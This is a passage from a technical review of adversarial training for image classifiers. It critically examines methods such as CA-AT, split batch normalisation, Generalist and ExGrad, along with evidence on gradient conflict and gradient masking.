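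Which γ is better also depends on the attack. Moving from 0.8 to 0.9 raises accuracy under AutoPGD by 3 points but lowers it under AutoAttack by about 10. Clean accuracy rises by 3.5 points, so the AutoAttack results show the familiar trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Xue and colleagues summarise each network by its mean accuracy over eleven attacks, which is 65.12% for γ = 0.8. That mean has little bearing on security, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best.

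A larger perturbation budget should make an attack clearly more successful. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists it as another sign of masked gradients when this does not happen. The last row below comes from *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021), which describes a different defence that passed this check.

| Network and attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | 32/255 |
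|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA-AT, PGD | 74.42% | 73.11% | 71.89% | 70.33% |
| CA-AT, AutoPGD | 63.01% | 55.55% | 48.86% | 44.55% |
| Equal mix, PGD | 47.03% | 42.48% | 40.50% | 38.77% |
| Equal mix, AutoPGD | 39.96% | 24.86% | 19.63% | 15.89% |
| *Modeling Adversarial Noise*, PGD-40 | 44.83% | 26.59% | – | 14.66% |

Quadrupling the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 32/255 lowers the CA-AT network's accuracy under PGD by only 4 points. These PGD accuracies must be far too high. Any perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 32/255, and AutoAttack already reduced this network's accuracy to 35.17% at 8/255. Its true robust accuracy at 32/255 is therefore at most 35.17%, half the accuracy measured under PGD.

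A badly configured PGD attack could explain some of this without any gradient masking. Accuracy under PGD also levels off for the equal mix, where the single-step attack lowers accuracy slightly more than PGD does at 24/255 and 32/255. During training, PGD took ten steps of 2/255. If Xue and colleagues tested with the same settings, PGD could move a pixel by at most 20/255 from its starting point, so it could not fully use the larger budgets.

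AutoPGD helps separate the two explanations because it sets its own step size. On the equal mix it works normally, cutting accuracy to 15.89% at 32/255, close to the comparison defence's accuracy. On the CA-AT network accuracy stays at 44.55%, although AutoAttack finds far more adversarial examples. Poor step sizes therefore don't explain the whole discrepancy, and something about the CA-AT network seems to make attacks that follow the cross-entropy gradient miss adversarial examples. This diagnosis is an inference from the published accuracies, and Xue and colleagues reject it.

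The network might, for example, produce class scores so large that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes, as Croce and Hein found in other models. Dividing the scores by a constant before running PGD would test this. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes another possibility, in which one term of the attack's loss dominates and steers the attack in a poor direction. The standard checks for masking don't detect this problem, and they can also lead to different conclusions. *Imbalanced Gradients* found no clear sign of masked gradients in Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, two defences that *Measuring the False Sense of Security* classifies as masked.

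CA-AT could encourage masking. When PGD fails during training, the cosine is close to 1, so CA-AT discards g_a and trains on clean images alone. Training with an equal mix would also gain little from an attack that failed completely, but CA-AT discards g_a as soon as the cosine passes γ, even if the attack still works on some of the images. Recording how often this happens during training, and repeating the measurement with a stronger attack, would show whether it matters.

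If masking did occur, failed attacks could explain both the lower μ and the higher accuracy under PGD, since they reduce the measured conflict and the number of errors. The lower μ in the runs with other training attacks is some evidence against this, but those networks were trained against the same attack throughout and could have learned to make it fail too.

### A comparison under the same strong attack

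Whether CA-AT improves robustness at all depends on how accurate the equal mix is under equally strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, the equal mix's AutoAttack accuracy should be no higher than about 40%, because AutoAttack includes AutoPGD. It could therefore be above or below CA-AT's 35.17%.

In one useful comparison in the appendix, Xue and colleagues tested both ResNet-18 networks with untargeted and targeted ℓ2 versions of AutoPGD.

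| Attack and network | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD, CA-AT | 67.00% | 60.30% | 56.52% | 53.31% |
| AutoPGD, equal mix | 52.22% | 30.36% | 24.05% | 21.15% |
| Targeted AutoPGD, CA-AT | 53.56% | 26.10% | 14.83% | 9.04% |
| Targeted AutoPGD, equal mix | 53.27% | 27.62% | 14.28% | 8.80% |

CA-AT leads by 15 to 32 points under the untargeted attack, but the lead disappears under the targeted one. This also happens on the ResNet-34 networks, where the targeted results differ by at most about 1.1 points. CA-AT has no consistent lead under targeted FAB, an ℓ∞ attack, either. On the ResNet-18, it is 3 points ahead at 8/255 but almost 5 points behind at 32/255.

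Read most favourably, these results show that CA-AT gives higher clean accuracy at about the same robustness, which would still be a useful improvement. However, the networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, so equal robustness to ℓ2 attacks doesn't guarantee equal robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. The published tables also seem to contain a copying error, since the four values for the equal mix under targeted AutoPGD appear again as the ResNet-34 equal mix's accuracies under the fast gradient sign method. The values fit much better in the ℓ2 table, where they are close to the results for the other networks.

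Xue and colleagues plot AutoAttack results for both methods only on CIFAR-100. They report that CA-AT still does better there, but by less than on CIFAR-10. These results are better evidence for CA-AT than the PGD results, although they don't give the numbers.

### The black-box test

Xue and colleagues tested CA-AT with Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, to show that masked gradients do not explain its gains. If CA-AT merely hid useful gradients, its advantage should disappear under this attack. They obtained these results on ResNet-18 networks.

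| Training | Clean accuracy | Under Square Attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.24% | 70.30% | 17.94 |
| Equal mix | 76.27% | 68.08% | 8.19 |
| Adversarial loss only | 74.56% | 66.84% | 7.72 |
| CA-AT, γ = 0.8 | 81.17% | 73.44% | 7.73 |
| CA-AT, γ = 0.9 | 85.30% | 75.09% | 10.21 |

In the first row, a standard network with no training against attacks keeps 70.30% accuracy under attack, more than the 66.84% of the network trained only on the adversarial loss. The standard network on RobustBench scores 0.0% under AutoAttack, so the attack used here was too weak to measure robustness. It may have had too few attempts per image or too small a budget.

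The drops also suggest a simpler explanation for CA-AT's lead under attack, that it mostly reflects higher clean accuracy. With γ = 0.8, Square Attack lowers the network's accuracy by 7.73 points, almost the same as for the two conventional adversarially trained networks. The clean accuracies here differ from those in the main results (81.17% against 86.59% for γ = 0.8), so these may not be the same networks, and we can't use this table to check whether Square Attack lowers accuracy more than PGD does on a given network.

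Two of the checks listed in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) are more informative. More iterations should make an attack more successful, and direct attacks should outperform adversarial examples made on a similar substitute network. *Modeling Adversarial Noise* reports results for the second check on its own defence, which scored 70.13% on examples made by PGD-40 on another network and 44.83% on examples made by attacking it directly.

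### Keeping the useful part of clean training

*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) reconciles clean and adversarial training over whole epochs. Starting from the current weights, it trains two copies of the network for an epoch each, one on clean images and the other on adversarial images. It then compares the two changes in weights layer by layer, uses projection to extract the part of the clean update that agrees with the adversarial one, and combines that part with the adversarial update.

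Each update adds up many gradient steps, and the two copies have different weights after the first step, so the angle between two such updates isn't the alignment of g_c and g_a.

Their motivation is that clean training can help robustness. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, they gave a network 50 epochs of standard training before the usual adversarial training. This network ended with higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under PGD-20 than one given only the adversarial training. It also trained for 50 more epochs in total, so some of the benefit may come from longer training.

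*RAMP* aims at robustness to three kinds of perturbation at once, with budgets on CIFAR-10 of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. An image counts as correct only if the network withstands all three. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 81.2% clean accuracy and 44.6% accuracy under AutoAttack by this measure, so its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack alone must be at least 44.6%. Compared with CA-AT at γ = 0.8, this network has 5.4 points less clean accuracy and at least 9.4 points more robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

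That comparison does not isolate the effect of the projection. *RAMP* also trains on whichever of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks gives the higher loss, and it penalizes differences between the network's predictions under the two attacks on images that the network classifies correctly under one of them. Jiang and Singh report that projection improves the balance between accuracy and robustness for single attacks as well as for several at once. They attribute the improvement to information from clean training. This explanation is compatible with gradient conflict as a cause of the trade-off but doesn't require it, because adding a helpful part of the clean update could improve a network even if the two gradients had never opposed each other.

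## Do the loss function and the normalisation layers create the conflict?

The methods in the previous section keep the losses fixed and change how the update combines their gradients. But some of the conflict may come from the loss function, or from normalisation layers that process clean and adversarial images with the same settings. Changing the loss or these layers might then prevent that conflict.

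### A different pair of gradients

Waseda and colleagues study adversarial training with an invariance loss, which penalises a network for representing an image and its adversarial version differently. Let z and z′ be the network's internal representations of x and x + δ. They start from what they call the naive loss,

a L(θ, x + δ, y) + b L(θ, x, y) + w Dist(z, z′),

where a, b and w are weights and Dist is the cosine distance between the two representations. TRADES has a similar penalty, but on the network's outputs.

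They measure the cosine between the gradient of the invariance term and the combined gradient of the two classification terms. The combined gradient is a weighted sum of g_c and g_a, so these cosines don't measure how well g_c and g_a align with each other.

The invariance gradient has two parts, because the weights affect the distance through both z and z′:

- the purifying part treats z as fixed and moves the adversarial representation towards the clean one;
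- the corrupting part treats z′ as fixed and moves the clean representation towards the adversarial one.

Waseda and colleagues argue that the corrupting part harms classification, since it pulls a good representation towards one that an attack has damaged.

The linear classifier from the worked example, with one strong feature and ten weak ones, shows how this can happen. Here the representation is the classifier's score, and the distance is half the squared difference between scores. The attack lowers the score of a +1 input. The purifying part raises the adversarial score by moving the weights along (0.7, −0.2, −0.2, ...), which is also the descent direction for the adversarial loss. The corrupting part lowers the clean score by moving the weights along (−1, −0.1, −0.1, ...), which is exactly opposite to the descent direction for the clean loss.

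The equally weighted sum of the clean and adversarial descent directions has a cosine of 0.85 with the purifying part of the invariance update and −0.88 with the corrupting part. These nearly cancel, as in the earlier example with 35 weak features, so the sum's cosine with the whole update is only −0.12.

### Stopping the gradient

A stop-gradient makes the software treat a quantity as a constant when it computes a gradient, just as detaching the perturbed images does when we measure g_a. Applying it to z leaves the value of the invariance loss unchanged but removes the corrupting part of its gradient.

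To test their explanation, Waseda and colleagues trained networks with each part of the invariance loss alone. With the whole loss, the cosine between the classification and invariance gradients fluctuated near zero. The gradients conflicted strongly when only the corrupting part was used, and the conflict largely disappeared when only the purifying part was used. This is good evidence that the corrupting part causes most of the conflict between these two gradients.

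A rise in the cosine after adding a stop-gradient is harder to interpret, because the stop-gradient also changes what the cosine measures. The "invariance gradient" then consists of the purifying part alone. In the linear example, this raises the cosine from −0.12 to 0.85 before the classifier's first training step.

Waseda and colleagues report that over 40% of weights are in conflict for the whole invariance loss. This is not evidence that the two gradients oppose each other, because chance would give 50%. If the entries of the two gradients follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, the share with opposite signs is arccos(cosine)/π, which is about 48% for a cosine of 0.06 and 26% for 0.68.

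In an appendix, they report that the clean and adversarial gradients have opposite signs on around 50% of the weights at every batch size they tried, with the share apparently rising in larger batches. They conclude that the conflict extends across the whole input distribution. But larger batches average out sampling noise, so if the full-data gradients had opposite signs on most weights, the share should rise well above 50%. A rise towards 50% suggests only that some of the agreement in small batches came from noise common to both gradients.

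### Separate normalisation layers

Batch normalisation rescales a signal using its mean and variance, then multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. If a batch mixes clean and adversarial images, the mean and variance may fit neither kind. Suppose a signal has a mean of 0 on clean images and 1 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. An equal mixture has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12, so rescaling with these values centres neither group.

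Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, connected this problem to robustness. They trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and tested it with a 2,000-step PGD attack targeting a random wrong class. Training on adversarial images alone gave 39.2% robust accuracy, but adding clean images lowered this to 20.9%. When they gave each kind of image its own batch normalisation layers and shared all the other weights, robust accuracy rose to 38.3%. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) uses the same arrangement to improve clean accuracy.

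*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out a practical problem with using two sets of layers, which is that images at test time aren't labelled as clean or adversarial. Waseda and colleagues avoid this by using the clean layers only during training and passing every test image through the layers trained on adversarial images.

They tested the stop-gradient and these split layers separately and together. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet, the WRN-34-10. The cosine is between the classification and invariance gradients.

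| Network | Change to the naive method | Cosine | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 0.06 | 82.93% | 46.50% |
| ResNet-18 | Stop-gradient | 0.68 | 82.47% | 45.21% |
| ResNet-18 | Split normalisation | 0.14 | 84.35% | 47.96% |
| ResNet-18 | Both | 0.59 | 85.51% | 49.30% |
| WRN-34-10 | None | 0.03 | 86.25% | 41.17% |
| WRN-34-10 | Stop-gradient | 0.31 | 86.60% | 42.04% |
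| WRN-34-10 | Split normalisation | 0.01 | 87.13% | 47.31% |
| WRN-34-10 | Both | 0.23 | 88.27% | 47.98% |

Alignment alone does not track the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On the ResNet-18, the stop-gradient raised the cosine more than tenfold, yet clean and robust accuracy both fell. On the WRN-34-10, split normalisation raised AutoAttack accuracy by 6.14 points while the cosine fell slightly. For both networks, and on CIFAR-100, the stop-gradient alone gave the highest cosine but never the best clean or robust accuracy.

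Removing the corrupting part seems to help once the normalisation layers are separate. Adding the stop-gradient to split normalisation raised clean accuracy by just over a point for both networks on CIFAR-10, and by about five points on CIFAR-100. Robustness changed less, from a loss of 0.20 points to a gain of 1.34. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since AutoAttack accuracy for the full method varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points.

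Waseda and colleagues say the stop-gradient alone gave a disappointing result because it weakens the invariance loss. The clean and adversarial representations then move further apart, which makes their mixture harder for shared layers to normalise.

The weaker invariance loss could also explain some of the gain in clean accuracy. Under the naive method, clean and adversarial representations had an average cosine similarity of 0.9985, the highest of any method compared, so the invariance loss may have been too strong. The paper varies the loss's weight w only for the full method. Reducing w in the naive method would show whether a weaker loss works as well as a stop-gradient.

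The full method also includes a small network that predicts z from z′. Adding this predictor to the ResNet-18 with both changes lowered the gradient cosine from 0.59 to 0.52, but clean accuracy rose from 85.51% to 86.29% and accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 51.46% to 52.40%. After further adjustments to the loss weights and the choice of layers, the method averaged 87.82% clean accuracy and 49.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 81.25% and 48.54% for TRADES. On the WRN-34-10, its clean accuracy was 6.6 points higher than that of TRADES, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was one point lower.

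They also found negative cosines in many layers of networks trained with TRADES itself. Modifying TRADES with a stop-gradient and split normalisation raised its clean accuracy on the ResNet-18 to 85.62% and left AutoAttack accuracy almost unchanged at 48.58%. The modified version also trains on the adversarial classification loss, so the two changes may not account for the whole gain. But removing the stop-gradient lowered clean accuracy to 82.13%, and removing split normalisation lowered it to 80.90%.

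### Is the mixture of statistics the problem?

Split normalisation gives clean and adversarial images separate statistics and separate learned scales and offsets. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, tested these two effects separately using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. A network with shared statistics but separate scales and offsets was as robust as one with fully separate layers.

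Rebuffi and colleagues also tried layer and group normalisation, which compute statistics for each image separately and so never mix clean and adversarial images. With shared scales and offsets, robust accuracy still fell to almost zero by the end of training. Xie and Yuille had found that group normalisation preserved robustness. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their own stronger, untargeted attack.

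Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind TRADES, ran a similar comparison in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an equal mix of clean and adversarial loss. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy. Where there were two sets of settings, they used the adversarial set at test time.

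| Statistics | Scales and offsets | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.06% / 7.03% | 93.70% / 0.48% |
| Separate | Separate | 82.77% / 46.19% | 61.84% / 23.14% |
| Shared | Separate | 81.86% / 44.63% | 60.02% / 23.43% |
| Separate | Shared | 85.49% / 42.96% | 55.91% / 10.64% |

At 8/255, the budget that Waseda and colleagues used, separating either the statistics or the scales and offsets restores most of the robustness. At 16/255, separate scales and offsets restore all of it, while separate statistics restore less than half. In another test at 16/255, swapping the statistics, so that adversarial images were normalised with clean statistics and clean images with adversarial ones, barely changed the network's robustness. Mixed statistics can therefore be only part of the explanation.

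At 8/255, the fully shared network scored 49.75% under a ten-step PGD attack, close to the 51.33% of the network with separate layers, but only 7.03% under the stronger AutoAttack. The gap between its scores on the two attacks suggests gradient masking.

Zhang and colleagues propose that clean accuracy and robustness are two tasks that each need some weights of their own. As evidence, they kept the normalisation layers shared but gave clean and adversarial images separate final layers, which raised AutoAttack accuracy at 16/255 from 0.48% to 16.50%. The two gradients can conflict only on shared weights, because a weight that only one kind of image uses gets zero gradient from the other.

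An invariance loss can achieve much the same result without separate layers. When Zhang and colleagues penalised differences between the clean and adversarial outputs of the fully shared network, its AutoAttack accuracy at 16/255 rose from 0.48% to 23.60%. Its clean accuracy was 68.86%, seven points higher than that of the network with separate layers. This may be why the naive method of Waseda and colleagues was already fairly robust with shared layers. The result also shows that an invariance loss can greatly improve robustness, even if part of its gradient opposes classification.

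Clean and adversarial images may need very few separate weights. Rebuffi and colleagues took a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, and duplicated only its classification token, a learned vector processed alongside the patches. This added 768 parameters to a network of 86 million. With the clean token, the network reached 83.56% clean accuracy on ImageNet, 0.92 points above standard training. With the adversarial token, it reached 49.87% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, close to the result of ordinary adversarial training.

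Waseda and colleagues saw a similar switch in their own ResNet-18. Using the clean normalisation layers at test time raised clean accuracy from 87.93% to 92.84%, but lowered accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.13% to 1.98%. Almost all the weights were the same in both cases, so conflict over them didn't prevent the network from learning what it needed for high clean accuracy or for robustness. The trade-off remained because the network had to use the same normalisation layers for both clean and adversarial images.

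### Separate networks

Some defences use a second network for clean images. In knowledge distillation, one network, the student, learns to match the outputs or representations of another, the teacher. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2020), or LBGAT, trains a student so that its outputs on adversarial images match a teacher's outputs on the clean versions. ARREST instead matches the student's representations to those of a fixed teacher that has had only standard training.

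Waseda and colleagues suggest that these defences work because separate networks have the same benefits as a stop-gradient and split normalisation. Their evidence comes from varying how many layers the clean and adversarial branches of their own method shared. Without split normalisation, the method struggled to become robust when the branches shared weights and did better with separate networks. With both split normalisation and the stop-gradient, it did best when the branches shared layers. Their modified TRADES also performed about as well as LBGAT, which had 85.50% clean accuracy and 49.26% accuracy under AutoAttack. However, similar accuracies don't establish a common cause.

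This explanation fits ARREST better than LBGAT. ARREST's teacher is fixed and can't move towards the student's adversarial representations, so the corrupting part is absent. LBGAT trains both networks together, and its matching loss also changes the teacher, which is meant to learn a decision boundary that suits the robust student. The corrupting part therefore remains, but acts on the teacher's weights. LBGAT's good results suggest that moving clean outputs towards adversarial ones isn't always harmful, at least when the two networks share no weights.

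*Generalist* (Wang and Wang, 2023) also separates the two tasks but ends with a single network. It trains one copy on clean images and another on adversarial images, while a third, global network holds a running average of the two copies' weights. From epoch 75, both copies restart from the global network at regular intervals, every five epochs in the best version. The adversarial copy supplies all of the average at first, and its share falls to zero late in training.

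Their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss only | 84.32% | 44.37% |
| Equal mix | 87.84% | 40.06% |
| TRADES, strong penalty | 83.91% | 48.20% |
| Generalist | 89.09% | 46.07% |

Generalist beats the equal mix on both measures, by 1.25 and 6.01 points. On a WRN-32-10, it reached 91.03% clean accuracy and 52.91% under AutoAttack, ahead of TRADES on both. (The equal mix's 40.06% is also far above the 7.03% that Zhang and colleagues found with shared layers. The two experiments used the same architecture, dataset and budget, so the collapse they saw must depend on other details of training.)

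These gains need not come from removing gradient conflict. Suppose both copies start at the same weights θ and take one plain gradient step with step size η. If the adversarial copy has weight λ in the average, the merged weights are

θ − η[(1−λ)g_c + λg_a],

which is exactly one step on the mixed loss. Any opposition between the gradients cancels in the average just as it would in ordinary training. Generalist can differ only because the copies take many steps between merges, may use different training settings and feed a running average.

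The running average may matter a great deal. When Waseda and colleagues added weight averaging to their method on the WRN-34-10, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.77% to 54.03%, without further separation of the tasks. In a fair test of Generalist, the equal mix would therefore get the same averaging. Wang and Wang chose the best checkpoint for each method using the test set, which probably makes all the accuracies in their table slightly too high.

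*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to three copies, one each trained on clean images, ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 attacks. It restarts the copies from the global network partly to keep them from drifting too far apart, so they are not meant to be completely separate.

Wang and Wang's experiments with the restart interval also suggest that more separation isn't always better. As they increased the interval from 1 to 15 epochs, clean accuracy rose and then fell, while robust accuracy roughly fell and then rose. If keeping the copies apart for longer only removed a harmful conflict, we would expect both accuracies to improve.

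## Can subtracting the clean gradient improve robustness?

Some methods for reconciling the two gradients give the clean gradient more influence. Xue and colleagues, for example, add more of g_c when it disagrees with g_a. ExGrad, which Ye and colleagues published in October 2026, almost always subtracts g_c instead. At every training step, it measures how three gradients affect the network's robustness on the current batch and uses the results to choose their coefficients.

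### Margins instead of angles

Ye and colleagues judge an update by its effect on the adversarial margin, the correct class's lead on a perturbed image, rather than by the angles between gradients. Suppose a batch has two perturbed images, there are only two classes, and the images' adversarial loss gradients are (4, 0) and (−1, 1). The average of these gradients, g_a, is (1.5, 0.5). A step of size 0.1 along −g_a lowers the first image's loss by 0.6 and raises the second's by 0.1. The average loss falls by 0.25, but the second image's margin shrinks. If the second image was only just classified correctly before the step and the first is still misclassified after it, the network may now get both wrong.

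With one image and two classes, measuring the margin would add little to the inner product with g_a, because the loss depends only on the margin and a small step that lowers the loss always raises the margin. Any advantage must come from looking at images separately, having more than two classes, or taking steps of realistic size.

In *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021) compared gradient cosines with a similar measurement as ways to decide which tasks a network should learn together. They took a trial step on one task and recorded how much another task's loss changed. The two methods did equally well on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes, but trial steps led to groupings with lower error on CelebA, a collection of face photographs. Trial steps can therefore reveal effects that cosines miss.

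### A third gradient, at perturbed weights

ExGrad combines g_c and g_a with a gradient from adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) introduced in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. AWP addresses robust overfitting. In one of their runs, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 84% accuracy on attacked training images after 200 epochs, but only 43% on attacked test images. They found that this gap was smaller when the adversarial loss stayed low as the weights moved in random directions.

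AWP therefore attacks the weights as well as the images. After PGD has perturbed a batch, AWP shifts the weights by a small amount v in the direction that most increases the adversarial loss. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights,

g_w = ∇_θ L(θ + v, x + δ, y),

then removes v and applies g_w to the original weights. The size of v in each layer is limited to a fixed fraction of the length of that layer's weights, 1% in ExGrad. The limit is relative because the scale of a layer's weights is partly arbitrary, as noted earlier.

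In experiments by Wu and colleagues, AWP raised a ResNet-18's final accuracy under PGD-20 from 44.44% to 54.73%. On a WideResNet-34-10, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.07% to 85.57%. Training took about 8% longer. AWP is therefore a stronger baseline to compare ExGrad against than ordinary adversarial training.

### How ExGrad chooses an update

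For each batch, ExGrad works as follows:

1. Compute g_c, g_a and g_w, then restore the original weights.
2. Take a small trial step against each gradient in turn, with a step size η_p of one-tenth of the learning rate. Record the margin of every perturbed image after each step, and restore the weights before the next.
3. Calculate each gradient's margin response, [m(θ − η_p g) − m(θ)] / η_p, where m is the margin and g is the gradient being tested.
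4. Use these responses to choose the coefficients β_c, β_a and β_w that give the best predicted margins for the combined step. The coefficients must sum to 1, and √(β_c² + β_a² + β_w²) can be at most R.
5. Update the weights with β_c g_c + β_a g_a + β_w g_w.

ExGrad divides each predicted margin by the standard deviation of the image's class scores so that margins can be compared across the batch. It then averages log σ(r), where r is the rescaled margin and σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)), which gives more weight to images with small or negative margins. The best coefficients are easy to find because the function is concave. The prediction assumes that the effects of the three trial steps can be added together and that the perturbed images stay the same.

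With two classes and no rescaling, log σ of the margin equals the negative cross-entropy loss, so ExGrad's criterion is closer to the adversarial loss than it may appear. Instead choosing the coefficients by the adversarial loss after each trial step would show how much the margin contributes.

The limit R determines how much subtraction is possible. At R = 1/√3, or about 0.58, all three coefficients must equal 1/3. A coefficient can be negative only if R exceeds 1/√2, or about 0.71. Its lowest possible value is −0.12 at R = 0.8, −0.33 at R = 1.0 and −0.53 at R = 1.2.

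### Why the clean coefficient becomes negative

Ye and colleagues tracked the coefficients while training a WideResNet-28-4 on CIFAR-10. At R = 0.8, the clean coefficient was negative in 58.4% of mini-batches in the first epoch and soon in nearly all of them. The pattern was similar at R = 1.0 and R = 1.2, with more negative values as R increased.

At R = 1.0, the coefficients at the most robust checkpoints of three runs averaged −0.326 for g_c, 0.601 for g_a and 0.725 for g_w. The clean coefficient is close to its minimum of −0.333, so the amount of subtraction seems to depend mainly on the chosen limit, and there is no evidence in the data of a natural stopping point before it.

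The best clean coefficient can also be negative when a clean step increases the adversarial margin. Suppose that a batch contains one image, and that the margin responses to the clean, adversarial and AWP gradients are 2, 6 and 7, so all three steps increase the margin. At R = 1.0, the best coefficients are about −0.32, 0.55 and 0.77, with a predicted response of 8.1. If the clean coefficient had to be zero, the best choice would be the AWP gradient g_w alone, with a response of 7. Because the coefficients must sum to 1, subtracting the less effective clean gradient allows more total weight on the other two.

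We can also see subtraction as an extension of the mixed loss. If we leave out g_w and use coefficients of −0.2 and 1.2, the update is

1.2g_a − 0.2g_c = g_a + 0.2(g_a − g_c).

Subtracting 0.2 times the clean gradient from 1.2 times the adversarial gradient gives the gradient of the mixed loss with λ = 1.2, outside the usual range of 0 to 1. Training with this gradient minimizes the adversarial loss plus 0.2 times the gap between the adversarial and clean losses. The gap can shrink because the network becomes more stable, but also because the clean loss rises.

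Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) applies a similar idea in ordinary training. It computes the gradient on clean images at weights shifted to increase the loss, much as AWP does on adversarial images. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Revisited*, Yue, Jiang and colleagues (2023) combined this gradient with the one at the original weights, using coefficients of γ/(1−γ) and (1−2γ)/(1−γ) respectively. The coefficients sum to 1, and when γ is above 0.5 the second is negative, so the gradient at the original weights is subtracted. The best results almost always came from γ between 0.8 and 0.95, but the gains over SAM were small. For a ResNet-18, the error fell from 3.68% to 3.62% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.97% to 19.42% on CIFAR-100.

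The comparison is imperfect because Yue and colleagues applied momentum, which carries past gradients into later steps, only to the gradient at the original weights. With their momentum of 0.9, each of these gradients eventually counts about ten times. This outweighs the gradient's negative coefficient at γ = 0.88, where the total weight is about +2.7, but not at γ = 0.94, where it is about −5.7.

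### Changing the coefficient directly

To test whether the negative sign matters, Ye and colleagues fixed the clean coefficient at several values on CIFAR-10 with R = 1.0 and let ExGrad set the other two. They also trained networks with all three coefficients fixed at the averages given above.

| Clean coefficient | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.91% | 55.53% |
| 0 | 83.27% | 56.44% |
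| −0.1 | 81.81% | 57.12% |
| −0.2 | 81.17% | 57.40% |
| −0.326, all three fixed | 80.85% | 58.35% |
| Chosen for each batch | 81.19% | 58.95% |

Moving the clean gradient's coefficient from 0.1 to −0.2 raised PGD-20 accuracy by 1.87 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.74. PGD-20 accuracy kept rising as the coefficient fell below zero, so subtracting the clean gradient raised it more than removing the gradient did. But the results also show the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and they don't include AutoAttack.

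If the coefficients still sum to 1, lowering the clean coefficient from 0.1 to −0.2 also raises the total weight on the two adversarial gradients from 0.9 to 1.2. Some of the improvement could therefore come from larger adversarial steps rather than from subtracting the clean gradient.

To test the effect of step length, Ye and colleagues rescaled every update in the full method to the length of g_w while keeping its direction. At R = 1.0, the original updates were on average 8.3% longer than g_w, and rescaling lowered PGD-20 accuracy only from 58.95% to 58.65%. At R = 1.2, they were 21.7% longer, and accuracy fell from 59.23% to 58.86%. Most of the gain under PGD-20 therefore comes from the direction of the update. The control doesn't show whether that direction improves robustness to stronger attacks.

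The fixed coefficients gave about three-quarters of full ExGrad's improvement over a clean coefficient of zero. Measuring margins for every batch added 0.60 points in this comparison. A fixed combination would avoid the trial steps, but Ye and colleagues had to run ExGrad first to find the coefficients.

They also removed one gradient at a time. PGD-20 accuracy was 56.44% without g_c, 56.39% without g_a and 53.37% without g_w, all well below full ExGrad's accuracy. They conclude from this that subtracting the clean gradient helps only when both adversarial gradients are present.

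The experiment doesn't support that conclusion if the coefficients had to satisfy the same constraints. If two coefficients sum to 1 and have a norm of at most 1, neither can be negative. Their squares sum to 1 minus twice their product, so a negative coefficient would push the norm above 1. Under these constraints, with R = 1.0, ExGrad couldn't subtract the clean gradient once either adversarial gradient was removed. This fits the results, since accuracy without g_a is close to AWP's 56.48% and accuracy without g_w is close to ordinary adversarial training's 53.41%. Repeating the test with a larger R would allow subtraction with only two gradients.

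### A negative coefficient and a positive projection

The clean coefficient alone doesn't determine the direction of the whole update relative to g_c, because g_a and g_w may also point partly along g_c. Ye and colleagues therefore measured the projection p defined earlier, which compares the update's effect on the clean loss with that of a pure clean step. They report p for epochs 151 to 200.

| R | Mean projection on the clean gradient | Mini-batches with a negative projection |
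|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.732 | 0.00% |
| 1.0 | 0.270 | 0.92% |
| 1.2 | 0.145 | 22.28% |

To first order, the average update at R = 1.0 still lowers the clean loss on its batch by 27% as much as a clean step with the same step size would. ExGrad slows progress on clean images but rarely reverses it. A substantial share of updates raise the clean loss only at R = 1.2.

The projection is the clean coefficient plus the contribution of the two adversarial gradients. At R = 1.0, the coefficient is negative in nearly every batch but can't be lower than −0.333, so the adversarial gradients must contribute between about 0.27 and 0.60 on average. Their weighted sum therefore has a positive inner product with g_c. This means subtracting the clean gradient can raise PGD-20 accuracy even when the clean and adversarial directions broadly agree.

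The weighted sum may still be only weakly aligned with g_c. If it is ten times as long as g_c, a contribution of 0.6 corresponds to a cosine of only 0.06. The sum doesn't determine the separate cosines of g_a and g_w. Shared noise from using the same images may also make all of these values more positive than they would be on the full training set.

### Comparison with AWP under stronger attacks

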